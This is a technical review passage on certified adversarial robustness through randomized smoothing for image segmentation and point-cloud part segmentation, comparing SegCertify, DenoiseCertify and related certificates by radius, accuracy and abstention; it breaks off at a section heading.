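Accuracy more than doubles at radius 0.17 when the number of runs goes from 60 to 120. The likely cause is that SegCertify needs a minimum number of runs to label any pixel at a given threshold τ, since better estimates of the same probabilities would not normally have such a large effect. A radius of 0.17 with σ = 0.2 requires τ = 0.80, and with about a million pixels SegCertify then needs at least 95 runs. At σ = 0.3 it needs 62. With 60 runs, it can label pixels only at the two highest noise levels, 0.4 and 0.5, and at 0.4 a pixel still needs 59 agreeing runs out of 60. The small budget thus requires twice as much noise, which lowers accuracy, and a comparison at 60 runs tests SegCertify close to the point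 where it cannot label any pixels.

Hashemi and colleagues, who also test HRNetV2 on Cityscapes, cite SegCertify as the main earlier approach and offer a different type of probabilistic guarantee. The Cityscapes results do not support their argument that methods such as randomized smoothing fail to scale to segmentation because the union bound weakens them as the number of pixels grows. SegCertify corrects for two million tests with 100 runs per image, and most of its loss in accuracy comes from training the network to handle noise.

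## How large a perturbation the certified radius covers

In the main Cityscapes experiment, SegCertify has a certified radius of R = 0.17, which is the maximum Euclidean length of a perturbation measured over the whole image. The colour change this permits depends on the scale of the input. The figures below assume that colour values run from 0 to 1, so one grey level, the smallest step in an ordinary image file, is 1/255. If the noise were added after the common preprocessing step that divides each colour by its standard deviation, the permitted colour changes would be four to five times smaller.

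### The radius in grey levels

A Cityscapes image has d = 1024 × 2048 × 3 = 6,291,456 colour values. Changing m of them by the same amount a gives a perturbation of length a√m, so the attacker can trade the number of values against the size of each change:

| Values changed | Largest change to each, in grey levels |
|---|---|
| 1 (one colour channel of one pixel) | 43 |
| 3 (one whole pixel) | 25 |
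| 300 (a block of 10 × 10 pixels) | 2.5 |
| 1,848 (a block of about 25 × 25 pixels) | 1 |
| 6,291,456 (the whole image) | 0.017 |

Ordinary image files store whole grey levels, so the perturbation in the last row cannot occur in one. A stored image inside the certified ball differs from the original in at most 1,848 values, or 0.03% of them. Brightening the whole image by one grey level is a perturbation of length √d/255 ≈ 9.8, or 58 times R.

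A person would hardly notice the uniform brightening or any of the changes in the table, so the certificate covers only some of the invisible changes. Cullen and colleagues also say that certificates in general are often too small to rule out imperceptible attacks. Larger radii help only a little. The largest in the Cityscapes results, R = 0.82, allows a uniform change of 0.08 of a grey level across the whole image. At that radius, Fischer and colleagues reached a certified accuracy of 0.77 by shrinking each noisy copy to a quarter of its width and height, while Anani and colleagues measured 0.36 at full size.

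A perturbation longer than R may leave every label unchanged. The Gaussian noise in each copy has a typical length of σ√d ≈ 627, about 3,700 times R, and the network still labels most pixels correctly. The noise points in a random direction, but the certificate has to hold for the worst direction an attacker could find.

### Why the radius does not grow with the image

The certified radius R = σΦ⁻¹(τ) does not depend on d, the number of values in the image. In the proof, only the part of the noise that lies along the perturbation δ matters, and its standard deviation is σ for any d. A larger image gives the attacker more values to change within the same radius.

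For an attacker who may change every value by at most ε (the ℓ∞ norm), the conversion is short:

‖δ‖₂ = √(δ₁² + … + δ_d²) ≤ √(dε²) = ε√d.

The certificate applies whenever ε√d is below R, so it guarantees a per-value bound of R/√d. The inequality becomes an equality when every value changes by exactly ε, up or down, so no larger per-value bound fits inside the ball. At R = 0.17 the image size makes a large difference:

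| Image | d | R/√d in grey levels | R needed for one grey level |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 32 × 32 | 3,072 | 0.78 | 0.22 |
| Pascal Context, 480 × 480 | 691,200 | 0.052 | 3.3 |
| Cityscapes, 1024 × 2048 | 6,291,456 | 0.017 | 9.8 |

Attacks that changed each value by one grey level reduced an ordinary network's accuracy on PASCAL VOC to 4.9%. Certifying robustness to a change of that size on Cityscapes at τ = 0.75 would require noise with σ ≈ 14.6, more than fourteen times the range from black to white.

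This assumes that σ stays fixed as the image grows, but sometimes σ can grow too. If we enlarge a photograph to twice its width and height, √d doubles. A network that first averages each 2 × 2 block can tolerate twice the σ, so R also doubles and R/√d stays the same. This works only if the extra pixels repeat information rather than add detail that the network needs.

*Projected Randomized Smoothing for Certified Adversarial Robustness* (2023) smooths in a low-dimensional space that leaves out features of little statistical importance. This can help because some perturbations, however large, disappear in the projection. For example, if we shrink the image by averaging each block of pixels before adding noise, raising one pixel and lowering its neighbour in the same block by the same amount doesn't change the network's input.

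### Whether another kind of noise could do better

Randomized smoothing can use noise other than Gaussian, and Cohen and colleagues hoped that other distributions would give equally natural guarantees for other norms. Work from 2020 showed that this is unlikely to work well for ℓ∞ attacks on large images.

In *Curse of Dimensionality on Randomized Smoothing for Certifiable Robustness*, Kumar, Levine and colleagues (2020) consider noise drawn independently for each value from the same symmetric distribution with variance σ². Their worst-case base model depends only on the sum of all d values. An attacker who raises each value by ε raises the sum by εd, while the standard deviation of the summed noise is only σ√d. On Cityscapes with σ = 0.25, this standard deviation is 627, and raising every value by 0.017 of a grey level shifts the sum by 423, which is enough to lower a top-class probability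 of 0.75 to one half.

For large d the sum of the noise is close to Gaussian whatever the original distribution, so changing the distribution gains little. The bound that Kumar and colleagues prove for the certifiable ℓ∞ radius is

(σ / (2√2 √d)) × (1/√(1 − pA) + 1/√pB).

With pA = 0.75 and pB = 0.25, this comes to 1.41σ/√d, compared with 0.67σ/√d for Gaussian noise. Switching from Gaussian to another noise of this kind can therefore raise the per-value bound by a factor of at most about 2.1, from 0.017 to 0.036 of a grey level.

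The noise might instead be dependent across pixels, or stronger in some than in others. *Random Smoothing Might be Unable to Certify ℓ∞ Robustness for High-Dimensional Images* (Blum, Dick and colleagues, 2020) allows any noise distribution that gives the guarantee for every base model. Such a distribution must look nearly the same after any permitted shift, since otherwise some base model could distinguish the two. The paper shows that for ℓ∞ attacks, the noise variance must grow in proportion to d for at least 99% of the input values. Smoothing therefore cannot certify an ℓ∞ radius much larger than the Euclidean radius divided by √d.

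Blum and colleagues' result describes how the required noise grows with d, and its constants are loose because they did not try to optimise them. For a perturbation of one grey level on Cityscapes and a gap of 0.5 between the top two probabilities, their explicit bound requires an average noise level of only about 0.49, while Gaussian smoothing needs 14.6. For an image of this size, their theorem therefore rules out much less than the paper's title suggests.

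*Randomized Smoothing of All Shapes and Sizes* (Yang, Duan and colleagues, 2020) gives the most general of these results, which allows the noise distribution to vary with the input. It requires that a confident label stay the same under every perturbation of length ε, and that inputs at distance 1 or more remain distinguishable after smoothing. Without the second requirement, one could use enormous noise and return the same class everywhere. Under both requirements, ε can be at most of order 1/√d for ℓ∞ attacks and of order 1 for Euclidean ones.

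All three papers leave the Euclidean case largely open. Kumar and colleagues and Blum and colleagues find no penalty for dimension in that case, and Yang and colleagues show only that the radius cannot grow beyond the distance at which inputs must stay distinguishable. That distance may be large for street scenes. For example, painting out a pedestrian 20 pixels wide and 50 high, with an average contrast of 0.3, changes the image by a Euclidean distance of about 16. These theorems do not make R = 0.17 an upper limit. Laousy and colleagues see the loss of information to noise as the real obstacle, so they denoise the image.

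*Mitigating the Curse of Dimensionality for Certified Robustness via Dual Randomized Smoothing* (2024) cites an upper bound on the Euclidean radius that, for Gaussian noise with fixed σ, stays near 5σ for any large image. The bound is 5/√d times the radius of a ball that holds a given share of the noise. The ball's radius grows roughly as σ√d, so the √d terms cancel. The paper's conclusion that the certified radius diminishes as d grows is therefore easy to misread.

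All these limits apply to certificates computed only from class probabilities. Yang and colleagues mention a method that obtains larger radii by collecting more information about the base model, but it is about 100 times slower. They prove their result for two classes, so it might not hold for a scheme that handles many classes jointly.

### Patches, weather and geometric change

Many realistic changes to a street scene are far longer than 0.17:

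| Change | Length | Multiple of R |
|---|---|---|
| An edge 1,000 pixels high, with contrast 0.2, moves by one pixel | 11 | 65 |
| A sticker of 20 × 20 pixels changes each value by 0.5 | 17 | 100 |
| Haze raises every value by 0.1 | 251 | 1,500 |

SegCertify can run on a photograph taken in fog, but its certificate covers only tiny changes to that photograph. It does not guarantee that the labels match those the same street would receive in clear weather.

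For some of these changes, one can keep the algorithm and replace the noise. Fischer and colleagues point out that only the way SegCertify draws the noisy copies and computes R needs to change. The threshold, the binomial test and the multiple-testing correction stay the same, because they apply only to counts of agreeing runs.

The ℓ1 norm, the sum of the absolute changes, is the natural measure when the attacker can change only a few values. Yang and colleagues give a general formula for the certified radius in this norm. With uniform noise between −λ and λ in every value, the radius at threshold τ is 2λ(τ − ½). At a standard deviation of 0.25 and τ = 0.75, this is 0.22, compared with 0.17 for Gaussian noise. At τ = 0.95, Gaussian noise gives a slightly larger radius, 0.41 compared with 0.39. In their ImageNet experiments, uniform noise certified 55% of images at an ℓ1 radius of 0.5 and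 25% at a radius of 4, compared with 48% and 14% for Laplace noise, the earlier choice.

Each kind of noise suits particular attacks. Kumar and colleagues prove that uniform noise can certify a Euclidean radius of at most 2√3σ/√d, which is 0.0003 on Cityscapes at σ = 0.25.

Smoothing can also randomise the parameter of a transformation instead of the colour values. For example, a uniform change in brightness adds the same number b to every value. SegCertify would draw b from a normal distribution, add it to every value in the image, and run the network. With σ = 0.2 and τ = 0.75, the certified radius for b is 0.13, or 34 grey levels on every value at once, compared with a per-value bound of 0.017 from ordinary smoothing. The guarantee can be this much larger because the attacker controls one number instead of six million. It no longer holds if the attacker also changes a single pixel in any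 other way.

The proof also applies to transformations for which applying two in a row equals applying one with the parameters added. Brightness changes satisfy this until pixel values are clipped at black or white. Image rotations satisfy it only approximately, because each one interpolates between pixels and loses the corners, and a valid certificate has to account for the difference. In segmentation, each label must also move with the object to its new pixel. Fischer and colleagues tested rotations on point clouds, where the coordinates rotate exactly. Real fog is even harder to certify because its effect depends on distance, it hides texture, and no single parameter describes it.

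### Demasked smoothing for patches

An attacker with a sticker or a printed poster can change a small area of an image by any amount. In *Certified Defences Against Adversarial Patch Attacks on Semantic Segmentation* (2022), Yatsura, Sakmann and colleagues present demasked smoothing, to their knowledge the first certified defence of segmentation against such patches. The method hides parts of the image in turn, fills them with plausible content (the "demasking"), and runs the segmentation network on each completed copy. It works with any segmentation model, without retraining.

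The guarantee holds because a patch has no influence on a copy in which the mask covers it completely. There are two versions, with different masks.

For detection, the masks must hide every possible patch position at least once. Suppose the network labels a pixel "road" on the clean image and on all its masked copies. If a patch changes the label on the unmasked image to "sidewalk", the network still returns "road" on the copy that hides the patch. The disagreement reveals the attack, but not necessarily which label is right.

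Recovery uses a majority vote over K copies of the image, of which a patch can affect at most T. If all K votes for a pixel are "road" on the clean image, at least K − T are still "road" after the attack, which is a majority whenever K is at least 2T + 1. For example, if a patch can affect two of five copies, three votes for "road" remain.

Recovery is much harder for the network than detection. Each part of the image can be visible in at most T of the K copies, so on average each copy hides more than half of the image. For detection, the masks together only need to cover the image once, so each can hide a small part. Results on ADE20K, a dataset of varied indoor and outdoor scenes, fit this. On average, Yatsura and colleagues certified 63% of pixel predictions for detection against a patch covering 1% of the image, but only 46% for recovery against a patch half that size.

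On a Cityscapes image, a 1% patch would be about 145 × 145 pixels. Repainting it from black to white is a perturbation of length 251, far outside any radius from Gaussian smoothing. Gaussian smoothing can cover a faint change spread over the whole image, but such a change appears in every masked copy, so demasked smoothing gives no guarantee against it.

### Whether a certificate makes a model secure

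Cullen and colleagues argue in their 2025 position paper that certified robustness does not yet amount to security. Wrong labels and attacked images can also have valid certificates, and they point out that attackers choose their own methods. An attacker can spread a change over all the values when the certificate is Euclidean, or rotate the image when the certificate covers only additive changes.

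The paper also warns that certificates can help an attacker. Someone who sees an input's radius knows that no successful attack lies inside it and can start searching further out, so Cullen and colleagues would show certificates only to people with trusted access. This matters less for SegCertify, whose radius is the same for every image and follows from σ and τ. Its abstentions reveal which pixels are unstable, but an attacker with a copy of the base model can compute those abstentions anyway.

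The paper's broadest concern is that the word "guarantee" may lead people who deploy these systems to drop other protections, resulting in "security theater". The paper supports this mainly by analogy with differential privacy, a method for protecting personal data, where formal guarantees risk becoming advertising. The prediction is plausible, but the paper doesn't report any deployments in which this has happened.

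Cullen and colleagues accept that a certificate offering only partial protection can improve security, but argue that misplaced confidence in it may do more harm than the certificate does good. They also argue against waiting until the methods mature to explain the protection to users, because even technical users need a clear account of its limits.

A stronger argument for certificates is that no new attack can break a valid one within its radius, whereas published defences for Cityscapes models seemed to work until Halmosi and colleagues tested them with better attacks. A certificate is also informative about an image that may already be under attack, because an attacker who stayed within R cannot have changed a certified label. Cullen and colleagues themselves accept that the prediction stays constant against an attacker with a known bound.

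For Cityscapes, the dispute is then about whether an attacker would stay within R. Someone who can edit the camera's output has no reason to stop at changing 1,848 values by one grey level each, and putting a sticker on a road sign easily changes the image by more than R.

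## Point clouds: part segmentation, surface normals and rotations

In a point cloud, each component's three numbers are coordinates, so SegCertify's noise moves points instead of changing colours. It can move a point from a chair leg onto the seat, whereas a road pixel stays on the road whatever its colour. Fischer and colleagues give this as the reason point clouds are harder to certify than images. The network often changes a point's label when noise moves it onto another part.

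The certificate requires the point to keep the label "leg" wherever it moves within the certified radius. This is the right requirement if an attack makes the scanner record a leg point in the wrong place. If someone has reshaped the object so that the point is now part of the seat, the certificate guarantees an outdated label.

### The ShapeNet experiment

Fischer and colleagues tested SegCertify on 100 ShapeNet shapes of 2,048 points each. Before adding noise, they centred each shape at the origin and scaled it so that its furthest point lay at distance 1. The base model was PointNetV2, a successor to PointNet, an early network that works directly on unordered points. PointNetV2 also takes the object's category, such as "chair", as input. The network's output is partly random, so they averaged three runs on each noisy copy, which the theorem permits.

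They trained separate networks with and without surface normals as extra input. A surface normal is a vector that shows which way the surface faces at a point. Trained without noise, these networks labelled about 90% of points correctly. Training at σ = 0.25 lowered this to 81% without normals and 86% with them. Certification at σ = 0.25, with n₀ = 100, α = 0.001 and Holm's correction, gave:

| τ | n | R | Certified accuracy, no normals | Abstention | Certified accuracy, with normals | Abstention |
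|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 1,000 | 0.17 | 0.62 | 32% | 0.78 | 16% |
| 0.85 | 1,000 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 44% | 0.71 | 25% |
| 0.95 | 10,000 | 0.41 | 0.41 | 56% | 0.62 | 35% |
| 0.99 | 10,000 | 0.58 | 0.20 | 78% | 0.39 | 60% |

Without surface normals, certification at the lowest threshold reduces accuracy by 19 percentage points, compared with three on Cityscapes. The noise is very large relative to the object. At σ = 0.25, it moves each point by 0.4 on average, which is enough to blur a chair leg into its surroundings.

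Accuracy declines steadily as τ rises, without the sudden drop seen on Cityscapes. At τ = 0.99 Fischer and colleagues used 10,000 runs, far above the minimum, so the abstentions come mostly from the network's unstable predictions. Few of the remaining labels are wrong. About 6% of all points have a wrong certified label at τ = 0.75, and 1% to 2% do at τ = 0.99.

For large radii, more noise worked better than a higher threshold. A network with normals, trained and certified at σ = 0.5, reached a certified accuracy of 0.53 at R = 0.82 (τ = 0.95), compared with 0.39 at a smaller radius in the last row of the table. Raising σ did much more harm on Cityscapes, but the network there had not been trained on the stronger noise.

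Training at σ = 0.5 and certifying at σ = 0.25 worked less well. Without normals, this combination reduced abstention at τ = 0.75 from 32% to 23%, but it also lowered certified accuracy to 0.57 and raised the share of certified wrong labels from 6% to 20%.

### A limit near the border between two parts

Some of these abstentions are unavoidable for any network that sees only coordinates. Suppose that SegCertify certifies one point as "leg" and another, at distance d, as "seat". An attacker can move both to the midpoint between them. Each travels d/2, so the perturbation has length

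√((d/2)² + (d/2)²) = d/√2.

The network treats the cloud as an unordered set, so two points in the same place have the same class probabilities under noise, and the smoothed model must give them the same label. A perturbation of ℓ2 norm d/√2 can bring two points at distance d together at their midpoint. If the points have different labels certified to radius R, and d/√2 is less than R, at least one of the two certificates is false. Points with different certified labels are therefore at least √2 R apart, unless there has been a type I error.

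At R = 0.17 this distance is 0.24, wider than many chair legs. At R = 0.58 it is 0.82, and the whole object is at most 2 across. More runs or a better network cannot remove this limit. Images don't have it, because an attacker can't move one pixel on top of another.

Surface normals can get around the limit. If the leg point faces sideways and the seat point faces up, the network can still tell them apart when their positions coincide.

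### The normals carry no noise

Fischer and colleagues add noise to the positions but not to the normals, so the certificate holds only against an attacker who can move points but cannot change any normal. The exact normals explain much of the gain from 0.62 to 0.78, because they give the network accurate information about the surface even though the positions are very noisy.

In ShapeNet, the normals come from the design model, so they can stay fixed while the points move. A laser scanner measures positions, and software usually estimates the normals from neighbouring points. Moving the points then also changes the normals, and the certificate does not cover that change.

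One remedy is to make normal estimation part of the base model, so that the normals are computed from the noisy points. The theorem then applies, but normals estimated from points moved by 0.4 would be nearly useless. Another is to add noise to the normals too and measure the perturbation over all six numbers of each point. Fischer and colleagues report neither experiment. For an attacker who controls the whole scan, I would use the 0.62 figure.

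### What R = 0.17 means as movement

As with images, the radius limits the whole perturbation, and the attacker can divide it among the points:

| Points moved | Distance each can move |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.17 |
| 10 | 0.053 |
| 100 | 0.017 |
| 2,048 | 0.0037 |

One point can move by 17% of the distance from the object's centre to its furthest point. If every point moves, each can move by less than 0.4% of that distance.

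Rotating the object moves nearly every point, so even a small rotation exceeds the certified radius. If the points' root-mean-square distance from the axis is about 0.5, rotating by a small angle θ, in radians, is a perturbation of length 0.5 × θ × √2048 ≈ 22.6θ. The certificate covers this only up to θ = 0.0075, or 0.43°.

### Smoothing over rotations

To certify larger rotations, SegCertify can draw random angles instead of random displacements, just as it can draw random brightness changes for an image. The theorem for this comes from Fischer, Baader and Vechev (2020), in *Certified Defense to Image Transformations via Randomized Smoothing*. It requires that parameters add when one transformation follows another:

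ψ_β ∘ ψ_γ = ψ_(β+γ) for all β and γ,

where ψ_β is the transformation with parameter β, here a rotation by angle β. The formula for R is the same as before, but R now limits the angle.

In the point-cloud experiment, three angles describe each rotation and all three receive independent noise. The base model was the network with normals trained at σ = 0.5, and the normals rotated together with the points. With τ = 0.75, n = 1,000 and a stricter α of 0.0001, the results were:

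| σ, in radians | R, in radians | R, in degrees | Certified accuracy | Abstention |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| no smoothing | none | none | 0.77 | none |
| 0.125 | 0.085 | 4.9 | 0.69 | 16% |
| 0.25 | 0.17 | 9.7 | 0.61 | 26% |

The network had trained on displaced points but not on rotated objects, so training on rotations would probably improve these figures.

However, rotations with three angles do not meet the theorem's condition. Addition doesn't depend on order, so transformations that satisfy the condition must give the same result in either order, and rotations about different axes don't. For example, turning an object by 10° about the x-axis and then by 10° about the y-axis leaves it about 1.7° away from where the opposite order would leave it.

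Chu, Li and Li (2022) make the same distinction in *TPC*. Two 3D rotations always combine into another rotation, but their parameters add only if both turn about the same fixed axis. Chu, Li and Li therefore describe the earlier segmentation certificate as covering rotations about a fixed axis, although the published experiment used three angles.

A weaker statement does hold for three angles. For a fixed cloud x, the label f(R_θ x) depends only on the three angles θ of the rotation R_θ, so ordinary smoothing applies to it. The majority label of R_(δ+ε) x, over random ε, therefore stays the same for all δ shorter than the certified radius R. But a deployed system receives the rotated cloud R_δ x and adds its own rotation, which gives R_ε R_δ x. This equals R_(δ+ε) x when all rotations are about a single axis, but generally not when there are three.

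For small angles, the difference is on the order of the noise angle times the attack angle. At σ = 0.125 and an attack of 0.085 radians, it is about 0.01 radians, or 0.6°. The published radius may well be nearly right, but a proof would have to account for this difference.

Fischer and colleagues also suggest covering all rotations by certifying a radius of √3π, which at τ = 0.75 takes σ ≈ 8 radians. With angles that large, the error is no longer small. It is simpler to draw the random rotation uniformly from all possible orientations. Rotating the object first then doesn't change the distribution of the network's inputs, so the class probabilities are the same for every orientation. This method doesn't need a theorem about radii, but the network must work in most orientations.

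### Covering general rotations with a grid

Chu and colleagues certify general rotations by again adding noise to the point positions. They choose a finite grid of rotations, apply each to the cloud and certify a Euclidean ball around the result. If the balls together cover every rotated copy of the cloud up to some angle, the label holds for all those rotations. This is sound for rotations about three axes because it never adds angles.

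The computation required depends heavily on the number of points. With R = 0.17 and 2,048 points, each ball covers rotations of about 0.43°, by the estimate above. Rotations have three degrees of freedom, so covering every rotation up to 10° takes at least (10/0.43)³ ≈ 12,600 balls, each with its own noisy runs. With 64 points, each ball covers about 2.4°, and the minimum falls to about 70.

On ModelNet40, a set of design models with one label per object, Chu and colleagues used 64 points and certified the correct class for 78.5% of objects under any rotation up to 5°. This fell to 69.2% for rotations up to 10° and 55.5% for rotations up to 15°.

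Their part-segmentation experiments use ShapeNet clouds of 64 points and rotations about the vertical axis, where angles do add. They compare the results with a deterministic method from Lorenz, Ruoss and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness Certification for Point Cloud Models*:

| Rotation about the vertical axis | Points certified and correct, Chu and colleagues | Lorenz and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
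| up to 5° | 87.8% | 85.7% |
| up to 10° | 86.1% | 84.8% |
| up to 180° | 70.8% | not reported |

The 70.8% figure is for rotation by any angle about the vertical axis. Chu and colleagues also certified 74.5% of points against twisting the shape by up to 180°. These figures and those in the table can't be compared directly with SegCertify's 0.69, which was measured on clouds 32 times larger, with a different network and with rotation noise about three axes.

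### Deterministic certificates

Lorenz and colleagues certify an ordinary network without adding noise, and their guarantee has no failure probability. They compute linear upper and lower bounds on each point's position as the angle varies. They then carry these bounds through the network layer by layer, and certify the label if no other class can score higher within the final bounds.

For 64-point clouds, the method certified that 96.6% of the correctly labelled points keep their labels under vertical rotations up to 5°. (The 85.7% in the table above is a share of all points.) For 1,024-point clouds, it certified 95.5% of the correctly labelled points at 5°.

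The bounds loosen as they pass through the network, especially in the layer where PointNet takes the maximum of each feature over all points. For classification under rotations up to 3°, the share of certified objects fell from 93.5% with 64 points to 37.1% with 1,024. In their segmentation experiments, Lorenz and colleagues tightened the bounds by dividing the range of angles into short intervals and certifying each one separately. With three angles, the number of interval combinations grows quickly. At 5° about each axis, they certified 58.7% of the correctly classified objects. Even small angles matter, because an attack they cite succeeded 95% of the time with three-axis rotations of at most 2.81°.

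For small displacements of every point, special training makes the deterministic method stronger than the Euclidean certificate. With 2,048 points per object, Lorenz and colleagues trained a classifier to 77.4% accuracy and certified 94.9% of its correct answers against changes of up to 0.01 in every coordinate. Such a perturbation can have a Euclidean length of 0.01 × √6144 ≈ 0.78, more than four times the 0.17 that SegCertify certifies. However, this classifier gives one label to the whole object, so it doesn't have to handle borders between parts.

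### Certificates for classification only

Most other certificates for 3D models have been tested only on classification. *3DeformRS* (Pérez, Pérez and colleagues, 2022) smooths over the parameters of rotations, translations, shearing, twisting and other deformations. For a PointNet trained on vertical rotations, the average certified radius on ModelNet40 was 2.64 radians for rotations about the vertical axis but only 0.21 for rotations about all three axes. For a PointNet trained without rotations and tested on scans of real objects, the vertical radius was 0.30, so the large radius on ModelNet40 depended heavily on training. The method adds noise to the deformation's parameters and keeps the original cloud fixed, so its three-axis result has the same gap as SegCertify's when a system receives an already rotated object.

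One could also use a network whose output is exactly the same for every rotation of the object. *Invariance-Aware Randomized Smoothing Certificates* (2022) shows that a certificate can then ignore the rotational part of an attack and apply its radius to the rest. But *Do We Still Need Rotation-Invariant Architectures?* (2026), a benchmark of classifiers, found that all three mechanisms it tested for building in robustness to rotation made networks more sensitive to noise. This is a serious drawback for smoothing, which needs predictions to be stable under noise.

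None of the certificates described so far cover an attacker who adds or deletes points, because they assume that the number of points stays fixed. *PointGuard* (2021) classifies many small random subsets of the cloud and takes a majority vote. If each subset has 16 of 2,048 points and the attacker has changed 10, about 92% of the subsets contain no changed point. *PointCert* (2023) gives a deterministic guarantee against the same kinds of attack. Voting is hard to apply to segmentation because a given point would appear in fewer than 1% of such subsets, and 16 points would show little of the object's shape.

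Zhou, Wang and Chen (2025), in *Certified L2-Norm Robustness of 3D Point Cloud Recognition in the Frequency Domain*, also use a vote, taken over subsets that group points by their role in the overall shape. Their bound limits how far each point may move rather than the total movement. They present it as the first certificate for point clouds under continuous Euclidean perturbations, but SegCertify and the method of Chu and colleagues came earlier. They also argue that smoothing fails on point clouds because small movements can change preprocessing steps such as sampling, but this is not a problem if those steps run after the noise is added, as part of the base model.

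The certificates compare as follows:

| Certificate | Tested on | Changes covered | Guarantee |
|---|---|---|---|
| SegCertify | part segmentation | moved points; rotation about a fixed axis | probabilistic |
| Lorenz and colleagues | part segmentation, classification | rotation, shearing, twisting, tapering; small moves of every point | deterministic |
| Chu and colleagues | part segmentation, classification | the same deformations; moved points | probabilistic |
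| Pérez and colleagues | classification | the same deformations, translation and general linear changes | probabilistic |
| *PointGuard* | classification | changed, added or deleted points | probabilistic |
| *PointCert* | classification | changed, added or deleted points | deterministic |

### LiDAR scans

LiDAR, the laser scanning that many self-driving cars use, is the most obvious application for point-cloud segmentation. Recent work on its robustness mostly measures how much segmentation worsens under attacks or faults. *LiDAR-SHIELD* (2026) attacks segmentation networks on SemanticKITTI, a set of labelled street scans. A Euclidean attack of size 6 lowered one network's score from 64.7 to 46.9. *Toward Robust LiDAR Semantic Segmentation for Real-World Deployment* (2026) tests networks on scans with simulated fog, snow, missing beams and other faults, but neither paper offers a certificate.

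At τ = 0.75 and α = 0.001, SegCertify needs at least 65 runs for a scan of 100,000 points, compared with 51 for a ShapeNet object. The number of points therefore does not prevent certification of a large scan.

The bigger problem is that a Euclidean certificate, however large its radius, does not cover attacks that change the number of points. *ATLAS* (2026) simulates two such attacks on object detectors, in which laser signals create false points or make real ones disappear. Detectors that did better on clean scans tolerated missing points better but were often more easily fooled by false ones.

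SegCertify is also slow. With n = 1,000, it took 54 seconds on one ShapeNet object. The sensors used to record the standard datasets produce 10 or 20 scans a second, so a system has at most a tenth of a second to process each one.

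## Reducing abstention with denoising and coarser classes

SegCertify abstains on a pixel when the network's prediction there changes too often under noise. One remedy is to remove most of the noise before passing the image to the network. Another is to accept a less specific class, such as "vehicle" for a pixel whose prediction alternates between car and truck.

### Denoising before segmentation

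DenoiseCertify, the method of Laousy and colleagues, avoids the accuracy loss from noise training by leaving the segmentation network unchanged and first denoising its input with a diffusion model, an image generator trained to remove noise of many different strengths. Generating a new picture takes many runs of the model, starting from pure noise, but a single run on a noisy photograph gives an estimate of the clean one. Other researchers had already used diffusion models this way to certify classifiers.

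A diffusion model numbers its noise strengths by timestep. At timestep t it expects an input of the form

√βₜ x + √(1 − βₜ) ε,

where x is the clean image, ε is normal noise with standard deviation 1, and βₜ falls from nearly 1 to nearly 0 as t grows. Smoothing instead produces x + η, with the image at full strength. Multiplying this by √βₜ gives the image the right strength and leaves noise with variance βₜσ². That equals the expected 1 − βₜ when

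σ² = (1 − βₜ)/βₜ, which means βₜ = 1/(1 + σ²).

For σ = 0.25, 0.5 and 1.0, βₜ has to be 0.94, 0.80 and 0.50, respectively. DenoiseCertify finds the timestep with the required βₜ, rescales the noisy copy, calls the denoiser once and segments the result. The counts, the binomial test and the correction for multiple tests are the same as in SegCertify.

The certificate still holds, as with resizing, because the denoiser and the segmentation network together form the base model f. Smoothing must add its noise before the denoiser runs. If the denoiser ran first, it could enlarge an attacker's change, and the radius would then apply only to the denoised image. Because the denoiser is part of f, the known limits on certifying large images also still apply. Laousy and colleagues suggest that denoising mitigates these limits by reconstructing the lost information, but a denoiser can only estimate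 lost details from the photographs it was trained on.

A diffusion model can also remove the noise gradually, one timestep at a time. At σ = 1.0 this takes 258 calls per noisy copy instead of one, and the results are worse. On Cityscapes, certified accuracy at σ = 0.5 fell from 0.65 to 0.52 and abstention rose from 36% to 50%. With repeated calls, the model behaves more like a generator and starts to change the scene. In one Pascal Context image, it removed a flower pot and a person reading.

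The figure of 258 calls leaves the units of σ uncertain. On the standard noise schedule, timestep 258 is correct for σ = 1.0 if σ is measured on the diffusion model's own input scale, where colours usually run from −1 to 1. If Laousy and colleagues added the noise on that scale, their radii would be half as large for colours that run from 0 to 1. I can't tell from the published algorithm which scale they used, so I use the radii as printed.

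### The gain of 21 points

Laousy and colleagues tested the method on 100 images from each dataset, with τ = 0.75 and n = 100. They used two segmentation networks. One was the noise-trained HRNetV2 from the SegCertify experiments. The other was a vision transformer (ViT) with about 570 million parameters, more than eight times as many, which had trained only on clean images. Certified accuracy at full scale was as follows, with abstention in brackets:

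| Dataset | σ | R | SegCertify, HRNetV2 | Denoiser and HRNetV2 | Denoiser and ViT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cityscapes | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.88 (11%) | 0.70 (26%) | 0.77 (24%) |
| Cityscapes | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.34 (40%) | 0.55 (41%) | 0.65 (36%) |
| Cityscapes | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.06 (31%) | 0.36 (60%) | 0.47 (53%) |
| Pascal Context | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.55 (22%) | 0.47 (27%) | 0.67 (28%) |
| Pascal Context | 0.50 | 0.34 | 0.17 (41%) | 0.42 (46%) | 0.54 (40%) |
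| Pascal Context | 1.00 | 0.67 | 0.08 (13%) | 0.15 (77%) | 0.28 (62%) |

The abstract reports a mean improvement of 21 points in accuracy. This is the average difference between the ViT column and the SegCertify column:

(−11 + 31 + 41 + 12 + 37 + 20) / 6 ≈ 21.7.

The average combines a loss at the lowest noise level on Cityscapes with large gains at noise levels where SegCertify's network was already failing. It also includes the effect of switching to a transformer. When both methods use HRNetV2, the same calculation gives 9.5 points, so more than half of the reported gain comes from the switch.

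That is partly fair, because the denoiser makes it possible to use the transformer without retraining it on noise. But the comparison also tests SegCertify only on full-size images. At half scale, SegCertify had already reached 0.86 on Cityscapes at σ = 0.5, with 10% abstention, compared with DenoiseCertify's best published result of 0.68 at any scale.

The comparison at equal σ is also less useful than one at equal radius. DenoiseCertify doubles σ to reach R = 0.34, whereas SegCertify can keep σ = 0.25 and raise τ. In the re-run by Anani and colleagues, SegCertify with τ = 0.95 certified a radius of 0.41 with an accuracy of 0.86 on Cityscapes and 0.53 on Pascal Context. DenoiseCertify's accuracy at the smaller radius of 0.34 is 0.65 on Cityscapes and 0.54 on Pascal Context. DenoiseCertify could also raise τ, but Laousy and colleagues kept it at 0.75.

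The clearest gain is on Pascal Context at σ = 0.25, where accuracy rises from 0.55 to 0.67 and mIoU from 0.22 to 0.48. The noise-trained HRNetV2 is weak on this dataset, so replacing it helps more than the detail lost to denoising hurts.

### What the denoiser changes

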